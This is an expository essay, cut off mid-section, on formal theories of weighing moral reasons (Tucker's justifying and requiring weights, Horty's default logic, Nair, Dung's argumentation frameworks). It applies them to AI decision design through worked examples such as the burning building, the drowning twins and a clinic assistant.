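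Tucker's *The Weight of Reasons* (2025) explains free choices by giving each reason two weights. Justifying weight measures how good a reason is at making an act permissible. Requiring weight measures how good it is at making a permissible act required, which it does by pushing the alternatives towards being impermissible. For example, you could spend money on a nice dinner or do more good by giving it to an effective charity. The pleasure of the dinner has more justifying than requiring weight, because it is enough to make eating out permissible but does little to make it required.

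Let *J*(A) be the total justifying weight of the reasons for A, and *R*(A) their total requiring weight. A is permissible against B if *J*(A) is at least *R*(B). Otherwise, B rules A out. With two options there are four possible results: both are permissible, only A is, only B is, or neither is. If each option had only a single weight, both would be permissible only in an exact tie, and at least one would always be permissible, because two options cannot each outweigh the other.

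When there are more than two options, Tucker compares them in pairs, as in a tournament. An option is permissible overall only if no alternative rules it out in a pairwise comparison.

Some philosophers reject the distinction between the two weights. Berker argues in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits* that it is not legitimate and that attempts to support it with parallel definitions fail. Tucker defines each weight partly in terms of the other, and compares them to necessity and possibility, which philosophers also define in terms of each other. A designer can test the two numbers by the verdicts they produce without settling this dispute.

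### The promise and the burning building

The standard test case comes from the philosopher Frances Kamm. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can keep your promise, save the child but get severely burned, or stand by and watch.

If you had made no promise, standing by would be permissible because of the burns. But once you have promised, standing by is wrong, because you could at least go to the café. This is puzzling, because the promise matters much less than the child's life. The reason for standing by seems strong enough to justify not saving the child but too weak to justify missing a lunch date.

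*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises Tucker's theory and works through the case with numbers from his book. Each cell below gives justifying weight first and requiring weight second.

| Pair | First option | Second option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café, standing by | 25, 25 | 0, 0 | The café rules out standing by |
| Café, rescue | 525, 25 | 100, 100 | Both permissible |
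| Rescue, standing by | 100, 100 | 500, 0 | Both permissible |

Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500, but it counts in favor of standing by only when the alternative is the rescue. Going to the café also avoids the burns, so avoiding them is no reason to stand by instead of going there. Against the rescue, going to the café has a justifying weight of 525, because it both avoids the burns and keeps the promise. You may therefore keep your promise or save the child, but you may not stand by.

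Without the second weight on each reason, the 500 for avoiding the burns would outweigh the 100 for the child's life, and the rescue would be wrong.

Yu and colleagues represent each option as an argument and say that one argument attacks another when the first option rules out the second. In this case, the only attack is from the café option on standing by. They prove that the permissible options are exactly the arguments that nothing attacks, a set they call the initial extension.

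Slightly improving one option doesn't remove the permissions either. If the child is holding a small dog, the reasons for the rescue might rise from 100 to 110, but standing by is still permissible when those are the only two options, since 500 is more than 110. Rescuing the child is clearly better, so this doesn't make the two options incommensurable. Chang's notion of parity would allow free choices between options that aren't exactly tied, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it cannot explain why someone may take the worse of two options. Tucker's *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons* concludes that parity cannot replace a second weight.

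### Picking one of two permitted options

Yu and colleagues also apply the model to a judge who must decide which divorcing parent gets custody. The law requires the judge to secure the child's best interests but does not rank the relevant facts. To illustrate, the child's stronger bond with the father is given a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, and the mother's better school district is given weights of 6 and 2. Custody with the father is permissible because 7 is more than 2, and custody with the mother is permissible because 6 is more than 3.

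Then one parent asks for shared custody. Based on how well the parents cooperate, shared custody has a justifying weight of 1 and a requiring weight of 4 against sole custody with either parent. Against shared custody, the bond has a justifying weight of 5 and a requiring weight of 3, and the school has weights of 5 and 2. Sole custody with either parent is permissible against shared custody because its justifying weight of 5 is greater than shared custody's requiring weight of 4. Shared custody's justifying weight of 1 is less than the requiring weight for sole custody with either parent (3 and 2), so either option is enough to rule it out.

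The judge still has to choose between the parents, so Yu and colleagues add a preference step. For each permitted option, they subtract the rival's requiring weight from the option's justifying weight. The father's margin is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so the father gets custody.

This step reduces each option to a single score again. A has the larger margin when *J*(A) − *R*(B) > *J*(B) − *R*(A), which rearranges to *J*(A) + *R*(A) > *J*(B) + *R*(B). The step therefore adds each option's two weights and picks the option with the higher total. The totals are 10 for the father and 8 for the mother.

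The same step also gives the wrong answer in the burning building case, though Yu and colleagues do not apply it there. The café's margin over the rescue is 525 − 100 = 425, while the rescue's margin is 100 − 25 = 75, so by this step you should meet your friend and leave the child. Justifying weight measures how well you could defend a choice. Avoiding severe burns is an excellent defence for staying out of the building, but it does not make staying out the better choice.

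The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rival rules. Daniel Muñoz ranks permissible options by requiring weight, and Robert Mullins ranks them by justifying weight.

| Ranking rule | Custody | Burning building |
|---|---|---|
| Larger margin | Father, 5 to 3 | Café, 425 to 75 |
| More requiring weight | Father, 3 to 2 | Rescue, 100 to 25 |
| More justifying weight | Father, 7 to 6 | Café, 525 to 100 |

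All three rules favour the father, so the custody case cannot show which rule is right. Only Muñoz's rule favours the rescue. Others, including Tucker, use a third weight for ranking options. Because the choice of rule can change the ranking, a system advising the judge should say that both parents are permissible choices before saying which one it ranks higher.

### When options rule each other out

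Yu and colleagues prove that two options cannot rule each other out if every reason has at least as much justifying as requiring weight. The proof needs only the totals. Suppose A and B did rule each other out. Then *R*(A) > *J*(B) and *R*(B) > *J*(A). Since each option's justifying weight is at least its requiring weight, it follows that

*R*(A) > *J*(B) ≥ *R*(B) > *J*(A) ≥ *R*(A).

This would make *R*(A) greater than itself, which is impossible.

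If each option's requiring weight is larger than its justifying weight, at least one option must rule out the other, so they can't both be permissible, and they may both be forbidden. If neither ruled out the other, we would have *R*(A) ≤ *J*(B) < *R*(B) ≤ *J*(A) < *R*(A), which would make *R*(A) less than itself. Suppose that in the clinic the reasons for a warning have a justifying weight of 4 and a requiring weight of 6, while the reasons for silence have 2 and 5. Silence rules out the warning because 5 is more than 4, and the warning rules out silence because 6 is more than 2. If the warning's justifying weight rose to 5, the warning would become permissible, and it would be required because silence would still be forbidden.

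Sophie's choice fits this pattern if her reason to save each child has more requiring weight than justifying weight, meaning it counts more strongly against giving that child up than it does towards justifying the loss of the other. A designer who never lets requiring weight exceed justifying weight rules out dilemmas between two options in advance, so if the system never reports one, that is not evidence that it never encountered one.

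### Weights that change with context

Jonathan Dancy objects that a reason's weight can depend on its surroundings, a view called holism, whereas a kilogram of butter weighs the same whatever else is on the scale. Dancy's coerced promise is one example of such a reason. Another is someone's need for help, which gives you more reason to help if you are the only other person around, and less if the need is their own fault.

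Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, accepts holism but denies that it is a problem for scales. Even physical weight depends on context, since objects weigh less in space than on Earth. On his account, each reason starts with a default weight. Features of the situation can then switch the reason on or off, or make it stronger or weaker, and only the resulting weight goes on the scale. In the clinic, the weight of a promise the patient had extorted would drop to zero before the assistant compared it with other reasons.

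Tucker deals with apparent failures of addition in a similar way. Suppose that helping Bert alone gives a reason of weight 10, and so does helping Ernie alone, but helping both gives a reason of only 18. Each benefit may reduce the other's weight to 9, so the weights still add up to 18. Other cases involve double counting. Heat and rain are each reasons not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone because rain makes heat more bearable. The basic reason is how miserable the run would be, and a designer should count that only once.

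A program can use this method only if someone can list the relevant features of context. Dancy thinks no finite list is possible, but Tucker disagrees. Even if Tucker is right, a designer may leave out a feature, and the program would then use the wrong weight without any sign of error. Priority rankings have a similar problem. Drechsler and Plump describe their privacy property as avoiding "unjustified disclosure", so someone has to judge whether a disclosure is justified before the comparison begins.

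A separate difficulty arises when an option's weights depend on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose that in every comparison each option's justifying weight equals its requiring weight, and that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 5 to 3. No two options rule each other out, but each is ruled out by one of the others, so none is permissible.

Yu and colleagues exclude such circles with two conditions. Under reason independence, the reasons for an option are the same whichever alternative it is compared with. Under weight independence, each reason also keeps the same weights. Both conditions allow a promise to be disabled, provided it is disabled in every comparison. If both hold, and justifying weight is never less than requiring weight, at least one option is always permissible. The option with the most requiring weight is permissible because its justifying weight is at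 least as large as its own requiring weight, and therefore at least as large as any other option's requiring weight.

The conditions also save the designer work. Ten options form 45 pairs, but under independence the designer needs only two totals per option, or 20 numbers in all.

However, both worked examples violate one of the conditions. Avoiding the burns is a reason to stand by when the alternative is the rescue, but not when the alternative is the café, which violates reason independence. The weight of the father's bond with the child falls from 7 to 5 when the alternative is shared custody, which violates weight independence. Each example still leaves two permissible options, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Without the conditions, the preference step can also select nothing.

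### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can observe that a promise has a weight of 25, so Tucker proposes inferring weights from judgments about what is permissible, because people are usually surer of those judgments than of the weights themselves. If you had to choose between enjoying a cookie and saving five lives, you would be obligated to save the lives, so the reason to save them must weigh more. A designer could collect many such judgments and look for weights that reproduce them.

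Dalia Drai objects that this makes the theory too easy to defend, since someone can always adjust the weights to fit a counterexample. Tucker replies that the same weights and features of context have to work across many cases, so a bad adjustment will give wrong results in other cases.

The independence conditions make this reply more precise. Suppose C rules out B but not A. With fixed weights, *J*(A) must be greater than *J*(B). If someone also judges that D rules out A but not B, *J*(B) must be greater than *J*(A). No fixed weights can reproduce both judgements. If the designer lets the weights vary with the alternatives, the judgements no longer conflict, and Drai's objection regains much of its force.

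*Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) studies a related problem for networks of arguments that attack each other. Each argument has an acceptable range for its final strength, and a network is rational if some set of initial weights puts every argument within its range. A designer could use a check like this to find out whether the desired verdicts are jointly possible before relying on them.

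Even consistent verdicts about what is permissible don't determine the exact numbers. In the burning building, avoiding the burns needs a justifying weight of at least 100, or standing by would be wrong even without the promise. Any number from 100 upwards gives the same permissions, but the preference step picks the café at 500, reports a tie at 150 and picks the rescue at 120. The designer therefore cannot use those verdicts to decide which of these results the system should give. The designer would need a further judgement that the rescue is better, and a rule that could follow that judgement however bad the burns were.

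Drai also objects that if we learn the weights from verdicts, the weights cannot explain how we recognise those verdicts. Tucker compares weights to electrons, which scientists infer from what they can observe. The comparison is fair as an account of how we could learn the weights, but an AI system that infers weights from people's verdicts can use them only to extend those verdicts to new cases, not as independent evidence that the verdicts were right. If several sets of weights fit all the known verdicts but give different verdicts on a new case, the system should report the conflict instead of relying on whichever set its designers happened to choose.

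## Treating reasons as default rules

The philosopher John Horty represents each reason as a rule with exceptions, such as "if you have promised to meet someone for lunch, meet them". The designer gives the rules no numerical weights and ranks only the pairs that have a clear order. The rules correspond to what W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty opposes them.

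Standard logic cannot handle such rules, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) observes that a new norm can override or invalidate earlier ones. Horty therefore builds on default logic, which Raymond Reiter developed for rules with exceptions. Thomason, in a review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, describes Reiter's simplest example of a conflict, in which Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. By one rule, Quakers are pacifists, and by another, Republicans are not. Reiter's logic returns two sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't.

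### Which rules bind

A default theory has three parts: a set *W* of background facts, a set *D* of rules of the form *X* → *Y*, and a partial order that gives some rules priority over others. A scenario *S* is any selection of rules from *D* that a reasoner might accept. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use Horty's definitions to design an ethical agent. Relative to a scenario *S*, a rule is

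- triggered if its premise follows from *W* and the conclusions of the rules in *S*;
- conflicted if *W* and the conclusions of the rules in *S* imply that its own conclusion is false;
- defeated if some triggered rule has higher priority and a conclusion that, together with *W*, implies that its own conclusion is false;
- binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that bind relative to it. An extension consists of the facts in *W*, the conclusions of a proper scenario, and everything that follows from them.

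In the earlier case of the lunch promise, a child is now drowning in the canal. One rule supports going to lunch and the other supports rescuing the child. The rescue rule has priority. *W* contains the facts that you made the promise, that the child is drowning, and that you cannot do both. The two rules give four scenarios to check.

| Rules accepted | Rules that then bind | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
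| None | Rescue | No |
| Lunch | None | No |
| Rescue | Rescue | Yes |
| Lunch and rescue | None | No |

If you accept only the lunch rule, the rescue rule defeats it, but the rescue rule conflicts with your going to lunch, so neither binds. If you accept both, their conclusions contradict *W*, and a contradiction implies anything, including that you do neither. Only the scenario with the rescue rule alone is proper, so you ought to rescue the child. The lunch rule is still triggered, so the promise remains a reason in this logic.

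The definition of defeat can give the wrong result when three rules form a chain. Suppose you have also promised to visit a sick friend across town, which has priority over lunch but not over the rescue. The rescue leaves no time for the visit, but the restaurant is beside the canal, so you could still get to lunch. The visit defeats lunch, and the rescue defeats the visit. Only the rescue binds, so the logic does not require you to go to lunch, although nothing now prevents you. Nair calls such cases "reinstatement" and notes that Horty's full system has further resources for handling them. A designer who uses only the basic definitions should test for such cases.

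### When no priority decides

Suppose that identical twins are drowning and you can save only one. There is a rule for saving each twin, and neither rule has priority. If you accept only the rule for the first twin, the rule for the second is conflicted but the rule for the first is still binding, so this scenario is proper. The scenario with only the rule for the second twin is proper for the same reason. The theory therefore has two extensions.

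The case of Sartre's student has the same structure. One rule supports staying because his mother depends on him, and the other supports leaving because his country is occupied. A partial order can represent his options as incommensurable, which the strict priority list in the previous section could not do. For example, the designer can rank the reason for leaving by a safe route above the reason for leaving by a dangerous one, without ranking either against the reason for staying.

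However, the order does not distinguish the twins from the student. In both cases two rules are unranked, which could mean that the reasons are equal, that they are incommensurable, or that the designer hasn't decided. Nair's version of the logic can separate equal from incommensurable reasons because its basic relation is "at least as good as". Two equal reasons are each at least as good as the other, while neither of two incommensurable reasons is. But Nair's procedure for deriving verdicts still treats them alike.

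Horty offers two ways to get from several extensions to a verdict. On the conflict account, you ought to do whatever belongs to at least one extension. You ought to save the first twin and you ought to save the second. On the disjunctive account, you ought to do only what belongs to every extension. Neither twin's rescue does, but "save the first twin or the second" does, because it follows from either rescue. (These accounts correspond roughly to credulous and sceptical acceptance, which the next section applies to arguments.)

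Under the disjunctive account, you therefore may not walk away from the twins, and the student may not take a job in another city that would help neither his mother nor the war effort. Duties unaffected by the conflict also still apply. If a third rule requires you to call an ambulance, and you can do so whichever twin you save, that rule is binding in both extensions. A program that stopped reasoning as soon as it found a conflict would not derive these prohibitions or the duty to call an ambulance.

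Horty also considers a third option: picking one extension, perhaps arbitrarily, and accepting all of it. This settles which twin to save, but the conclusion "you ought to save the first twin" then depends on the pick as much as on the reasons. A system that reports this conclusion to a user should add that it could equally have chosen the second twin.

Thomason thinks an agent making plans needs something like the third option. Intentions have to be specific, and the steps common to several alternative plans will probably not form a coherent plan. For example, the student could leave through Spain or by boat. Both plans might begin with packing a bag and saying goodbye to his mother, but those steps alone would not get him to Britain. Thomason wants the agent to choose between such plans on the basis of reasons, and says neither the sceptical nor the credulous method provides for this.

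### Can verdicts conflict?

Many philosophers reject the conflict account because they deny that two verdicts can conflict once an agent has considered everything. Thomason finds Horty's rebuttal of their arguments convincing and concludes that both accounts are viable.

The main logical argument described earlier combines the two oughts into a single ought to save both twins, which is impossible. The conflict account blocks this step because no extension contains both rescues. It makes each rescue both required and forbidden, but no contradiction spreads through the system because each extension is consistent by itself.

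Considering everything can still leave more than one answer, although the phrase "all things considered" seems to imply only one. In Horty's logic, considering everything means checking every rule against every priority. With the twins, this leaves two extensions, and the theory contains nothing further to weigh that could decide between them.

David Brink favoured the disjunctive answer, that you are required to save one twin or the other. He based verdicts on reasons that beat their competitors. The reason to save one twin does not beat the reason to save the other, so you are not required to save either one in particular. Horty showed that this standard is too demanding for Brink's own purposes, because without a reason that beats its competitors, you cannot derive even the requirement to save one or the other. The disjunctive account avoids the problem by starting from reasons that nothing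 beats, which include the reasons for saving each twin.

Neither the conflict account nor the disjunctive account tells you which twin to save, so the objection that conflicting oughts give no guidance applies to both. The accounts differ more in what follows once you have saved one. On the conflict account, you have failed to do something you ought to have done, while on the disjunctive account you have done all that was required.

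### Reasons about reasons

So far the designer has fixed the priorities in advance. In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty also allows rules whose conclusions rank one rule above another, so the ranking depends on the circumstances. The clinic's assistant, for example, has one rule for keeping the confidence and one for warning the colleague. A third rule could give the warning rule priority if the clinic's policy puts safety first. Whenever the clinic has such a policy, the only proper scenario contains the third rule and the warning rule.

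The ranking itself can be disputed. If the patient's contract says that confidentiality comes first, and nothing ranks the contract against the policy, there are two extensions again. In one, the policy prevails and the assistant must warn the colleague. In the other, the contract prevails and the assistant must stay silent. A further rule, such as one that the later document prevails, would settle the matter. If the assistant has no such rule, it can at least ask which document governs, which is more precise than asking what to do.

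Horty treats undercutting similarly, with rules that exclude other rules. An excluded rule doesn't count as triggered, even if its premise is true. If the patient extorted the clinic's promise, an exclusion rule excludes the confidentiality rule, and the assistant no longer has a reason to stay silent. A defeated rule, by contrast, is still triggered and still supplies a reason. Horty can therefore keep general rules, which Dancy wanted to do without, and still accept Dancy's point that context can cancel a reason.

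Exclusionary reasons work the same way. In Raz's school example, a rule about Colin's promise to his wife excludes the rule about cost. The exclusion rule can itself be excluded, so cost counts again if Colin's wife releases him from the promise.

Exclusion also affects how caution works. Thomason points out that a sceptical system, which ignores any rule below some threshold of confidence, may reach conclusions that a less sceptical system would not. Suppose an anonymous note says that the patient's threat was a hoax. An assistant that gives the note some credence may exclude the threat as a reason and give no warning. A more sceptical assistant, with a higher threshold, ignores the note and concludes that it must warn the colleague.

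Some theories have no extension. Suppose a message to the assistant reads "disregard this message", and the assistant has a rule to follow it. The rule binds if the assistant doesn't accept it, but excludes itself and no longer binds if the assistant does, so no scenario is proper. On the conflict account, nothing follows from such a theory. On the disjunctive account, read literally, everything follows, because every statement is trivially in all the extensions when there are none. The program would conclude that every act is required, so it should first check that an extension exists.

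### Deriving further reasons

Reasons often support acts that no rule mentions. In Nair's first example, drivers who have a legal reason to stay below fifty miles per hour also have a reason to stay below a hundred. In the second, Smith's country gives him a reason to fight or do alternative service, and his pacifist religion gives him a reason not to fight, so he has a reason to do alternative service.

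Two principles explain both examples:

1. If there is a reason to do one act, and doing it involves doing a second, there is a reason to do the second.
2. If there is a reason to do each of two acts, and the agent can do both, there is a reason to do both.

But when reasons conflict, these principles produce a reason for anything the agent can do. In the clinic, the assistant has a reason to warn the colleague and a reason not to. If it warns her, it either warns her or deletes the patient's records, so by the first principle it has a reason to do one or the other. It can do one or the other without warning her, so by the second principle it has a reason to do that. Doing that involves deleting the records, so by the first principle it has a reason to delete them. The same argument works for any other act.

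Reasons do conflict, so one of the principles must be given up. Nair keeps the first and restricts the second to non-derivative reasons, those that don't come from other reasons. The reason to warn or delete is derivative, so it cannot combine with the reason not to warn. In Smith's case, both starting reasons are non-derivative, so the argument still works.

Nair then defines reasons and verdicts with the same construction, which uses the largest sets of acts that the agent has non-derivative reasons to do and can do together. The agent has a reason to do anything involved in at least one of these sets. To find what the agent ought to do, Nair drops every reason that a better, incompatible one defeats and forms the sets again. The agent ought to do whatever is involved in all of the new sets. These sets match Horty's proper scenarios as long as no rule's conclusion triggers or excludes another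 rule.

The largest sets matter when an agent can do most of what it has reason to do. In another of Nair's cases, Sally has promised to meet Tom for lunch, Jack for coffee and Ann for dinner. The promises are equally important, and she can keep any two but not all three. Each of the three largest sets contains two meetings, so she ought to keep two promises. A weaker rule that required her to keep only one would let her break the other two.

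This result depends on how the designer writes the rules. Nair notes that if Sally's only non-derivative reason were to keep all her promises, it would not follow that she ought to keep two of them. A program with the single rule "keep all your promises" would drop the rule because it conflicts with the facts, and would then let Sally stay at home. The user would see no verdict about the promises because of how one rule was worded, not because Sally's situation was difficult.

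Nair also disagrees with Horty about explanation. On the disjunctive account you ought to save one twin or the other, but no rule has that as its conclusion, so in Horty's system there is no reason for it. Nair considers it a drawback that something can be required without any reason for it. In Nair's version there is a derivative reason to save one or the other, and the two original reasons explain both that reason and the verdict. An assistant that had to justify such a verdict could therefore cite the danger to each twin.

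### Agents that learn their rules

In a review, Thomason asks how an agent could acquire default rules, and doubts that anyone has a good theory of how to tell evidence against a rule from an exception to it. Baum and colleagues propose that a person, or a program standing in for one, should correct the agent case by case. They apply this to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

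Their example is a robot on a grid that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot enters a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. The robot's reason theory consists of default rules and a ranking, both of which start out empty. At each time step, the robot does the following:

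1. It reads off the morally relevant facts, such as that someone is drowning.
2. It checks whether any single next move fits all the triggered rules, and records a conflict if none does.
3. It computes the proper scenarios and, if there are several, picks one at random.
4. It removes every move that doesn't fit the chosen scenario, and takes whichever remaining move best serves the delivery.

The filter in the last step is called a shield. Suppose the robot has learned to wait when someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, but not which rule takes priority. Someone is drowning on the far side of the bridge, and someone else is standing on it. If the robot picks the waiting rule, the shield removes only the move onto the bridge.

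A "moral judge" then reviews the move. If the move was wrong, the judge names the obligation the robot should have followed and the reason for it, for example that it should have rescued the person because she was drowning. The robot adds this rule if it is new, and ranks it above every rule in the scenario it had picked. From then on, it will push the person off the bridge to reach the one in the water. Baum and colleagues stipulate this ranking for their example, but a judge who thought harming someone is worse than failing to save someone would teach the opposite ranking.

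When no priority settles a conflict, the design picks at random. It neither abstains nor defers, since the judge comments only after the robot has moved. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) explains that the random pick prevents the paralysis of Buridan's ass. In this case, though, standing still is not neutral, because the rule for waiting requires it. A robot that stopped to ask for help would in effect be following that rule while it waited for an answer.

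The algorithm also makes a new random pick at every step. If the conflict lasts for three steps and nobody corrects the robot, the chance that it will have moved onto the bridge is 7/8, not 1/2. A designer who wants an even chance would have to make the robot stick to its first pick.

The learning rule has two further weaknesses. First, it ranks the new rule above all the rules that the robot was following, even those it could have obeyed at the same time. Suppose the robot waits correctly at the bridge but ignores someone who greets it, and the judge says it should have returned the greeting. The robot will then rank greeting people above not pushing them into the water, and will act on this if the two conflict. Second, judges may disagree. If one ranks rescuing above waiting and another later does the reverse, each rule defeats the other and neither binds. The shield then removes nothing,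 and the robot is free to deliver its package regardless of both people. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future work.

Baum and colleagues did not test their design. Dargasz built a first prototype for a master's thesis at Saarland University and ran it in simulated versions of the bridge world. The robot learned both rules and their ranking from feedback, and followed them. Dargasz compared it with an agent whose designers combine moral and practical rewards into one score, weighted so that the best strategy is always the most ethical one. Dargasz considers the results promising but reports limitations in the architecture and the prototype. The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the tests show that the robot can recover a consistent set of rules that someone has already written, but not that it could learn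 from people who disagree or change their minds.

Dargasz's version separates moral constraints, such as not pushing anyone, from moral goals, such as completing a rescue. A constraint usually leaves several moves open, while for each goal a trained network selects exactly one next move. Two goals therefore count as conflicting whenever their networks select different moves, even if the robot has time to achieve one and then the other. The robot would then pick one goal at random, although it should achieve both.

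Both works swap the definitions of Horty's two accounts, but the robot follows the disjunctive account as defined here. It meets the requirement to follow one proper scenario or another because it fulfils everything in one of them.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other kinds of agent, including language models. In its architecture, one module uses explicit reasons to determine which types of action are permissible, a second contains the original agent and chooses how to act within those limits, and a third blocks any action that breaks them. A "moral advisor", which can be a user, an expert committee or a written constitution, takes over the judge's role. The main example is an AI therapist that has to balance confidentiality against the risk that a patient will harm someone, much like the clinic's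 assistant.

Feedback after the fact is a poor way to learn how to rank confidentiality and safety, since the assistant might have to let someone get hurt first. But the advisor can also supply rules directly, so a clinic that foresees the conflict could set the ranking before any patient uses the system.

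## Arguments that attack each other: grounded, preferred and stable extensions

A designer who cannot rank confidentiality against safety can still record that the arguments for them conflict, and which other arguments affect that conflict. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) showed how a program can use a list of arguments and a list of the attacks between them to decide which arguments to accept.

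Dung's theory formalises the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for refusing to recognise his own. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. These arguments attack each other, so neither speaker has won. The first then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. This attacks the reply, and if the second does not answer it, the first speaker's two arguments stand.

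### The definitions

An argumentation framework is a pair (*AR*, *attacks*). *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* is a set of ordered pairs, where (A, B) means that A attacks B. On paper it is a graph with an arrow for each attack. It contains nothing about the arguments' content or strength. The clinic's framework starts with two arguments:

- K: keep the confidence and treat the patient today.
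- W: warn the colleague today.

The assistant cannot do both, so K attacks W and W attacks K.

Let *E* be a set of arguments from a framework.

- *E* is conflict-free if no member of *E* attacks a member of *E*.
- *E* defends an argument A if, whenever some argument attacks A, a member of *E* attacks that attacker.
- *E* is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- *E* is a complete extension if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
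- *E* is the grounded extension if it is the smallest complete extension.
- *E* is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
- *E* is a stable extension if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.

Researchers call a rule for choosing extensions a "semantics". Under the grounded semantics, a reasoner accepts as little as a complete extension allows. Under the preferred semantics, it accepts as much as it can defend. Under the stable semantics, it either accepts or rejects every argument.

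In the clinic, {K, W} is not conflict-free. {K} is admissible because K attacks its only attacker, and {W} is admissible for the same reason. The empty set is also admissible, since it has no members to defend. All three sets are complete, so the grounded extension is empty, and {K} and {W} are each preferred and stable.

We now add J, the argument that the threat was a joke. J attacks W, and nothing attacks J. Every set defends an argument without attackers, so every complete extension contains J. J also defends K by attacking W. The only complete extension is therefore {J, K}. It is grounded, preferred and stable, so the assistant should keep the confidence.

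An arrow doesn't show whether an argument undercuts its target, as J undercuts W, or rebuts it, as K does. A program that has to explain its conclusions must store that difference separately.

### Computing the grounded extension

A program can build the grounded extension by giving arguments one of three labels:

1. Label as *in* every argument whose attackers are all *out*. In the first round, these are the arguments that nothing attacks.
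2. Label as *out* every argument that an *in* argument attacks.
3. Repeat both steps until a round adds no new labels.
4. Label the remaining arguments as undecided.

With J in the framework, the first round labels J *in* and W *out*, and the second labels K *in*. Suppose a receptionist then reports that the patient repeated the threat and was serious. Her report attacks J, so the program labels the report *in* and J *out*. That leaves only the mutual attack between K and W, so both end up undecided. The new evidence of danger restores the argument for a warning, but not enough for the program to accept it.

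The procedure never accepts two arguments that attack each other, because by Dung's Fundamental Lemma, an admissible set remains admissible if we add an argument that it defends. Suppose an admissible set *E* defends A, but A attacks or is attacked by some member B of *E*. If B attacks A, then *E* attacks B, because *E* defends A. If A attacks B, then some member C of *E* attacks A, because *E* defends B, and *E* must then attack C to defend A. Either way, *E* attacks one of its own members, which an admissible set cannot do.

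The labels distinguish rejected arguments from undecided ones. W is not in the grounded extension with or without J, but it is *out* with J and undecided without it. A doctor reading the assistant's report would want to know whether the case for a warning had been rejected or was still unresolved.

An undecided argument can also keep other arguments undecided. Suppose the assistant is about to send the colleague her usual rota, which puts her on the patient's ward today. W attacks the argument for sending it, so that argument is undecided as long as W is. A program that deleted K and W because they were deadlocked would find no objection to the rota and send it. Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, discusses the same problem under the name "zombie arguments", which are neither alive nor fully dead.

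*A labelling approach for ideal and stage semantics* explains that labelling an argument undecided means that one "abstains from an explicit judgment". This is not abstention in the sense defined earlier. Admissible sets allow something closer to it. Since the empty set is always admissible, a reasoner could accept nothing even with J present, despite having sufficient grounds to accept K. Complete extensions remove this freedom, as Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin explain in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*. A reasoner may leave an argument open only if it has sufficient grounds neither to accept it nor to reject it.

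### Which extensions exist

Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which is part of every preferred extension. Dung also proved that every framework has at least one preferred extension. The empty set is always admissible, and in a finite framework we can enlarge it until no larger admissible set exists. Every stable extension is preferred, but a preferred extension need not be stable. For example, if a framework's only argument attacks itself, its only preferred extension is the empty set, and it has no stable extension.

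Another of Dung's theorems implies that a finite framework without circles of attacks has exactly one complete extension, which is grounded, preferred and stable. So a question can stay open only if the graph contains a circle. K and W form one because they attack each other. A designer who ranked warnings above confidentiality could break it by removing the arrow from K to W, and a later section covers such rankings. But a circle doesn't always leave a question open, since J settled the question here without removing either arrow.

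Dung showed that Reiter's default logic is a special case of this theory, and that the extensions of a default theory correspond to the stable extensions of an argumentation framework. A default theory with no extension therefore translates into a framework with no stable extension, but that framework still has a preferred one.

### Defence by a third argument

The basic definitions of default logic gave the wrong result for the chain of lunch, sick friend and drowning child. In an argumentation framework, the rescue attacks the visit to the friend, and the visit attacks lunch. The procedure labels the rescue *in*, the visit *out* and lunch *in*, so you should rescue the child and then go to lunch. Prakken and Nair both call this reinstatement.

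Horty objected that reinstatement can restore arguments that should stay defeated. Suppose Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, new employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, and new employees in department X tend to have at least half a million. The rule about department X defeats the rule about new employees, which had defeated the general rule about Microsoft employees. The general rule then applies again, and we wrongly conclude that a new employee in department X is a millionaire.

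Prakken agrees that the conclusion is wrong but blames the way the example is written. Being new makes someone an exception to the general rule, so the designer should include a separate argument that undercuts that rule. The department doesn't affect this argument, so the general rule remains undercut.

Prakken's sentencing example shows why reinstatement is worth keeping. Up to six years in prison is acceptable for theft, but no more than three if the thief stole out of poverty. For theft during a riot, only a sentence of more than four years is acceptable. The riot rule takes priority over the poverty rule, which takes priority over the general one. If someone stole out of poverty during a riot, the riot rule defeats the poverty rule and the six-year limit applies again, so the sentence should be between four and six years. Prakken suggests that a stronger reason about severity outweighs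 a weaker one without cancelling it. Before drawing the attack arrows, a designer therefore has to decide whether a stronger reason merely outweighs a weaker one or cancels it.

### Accepting what some or all extensions contain

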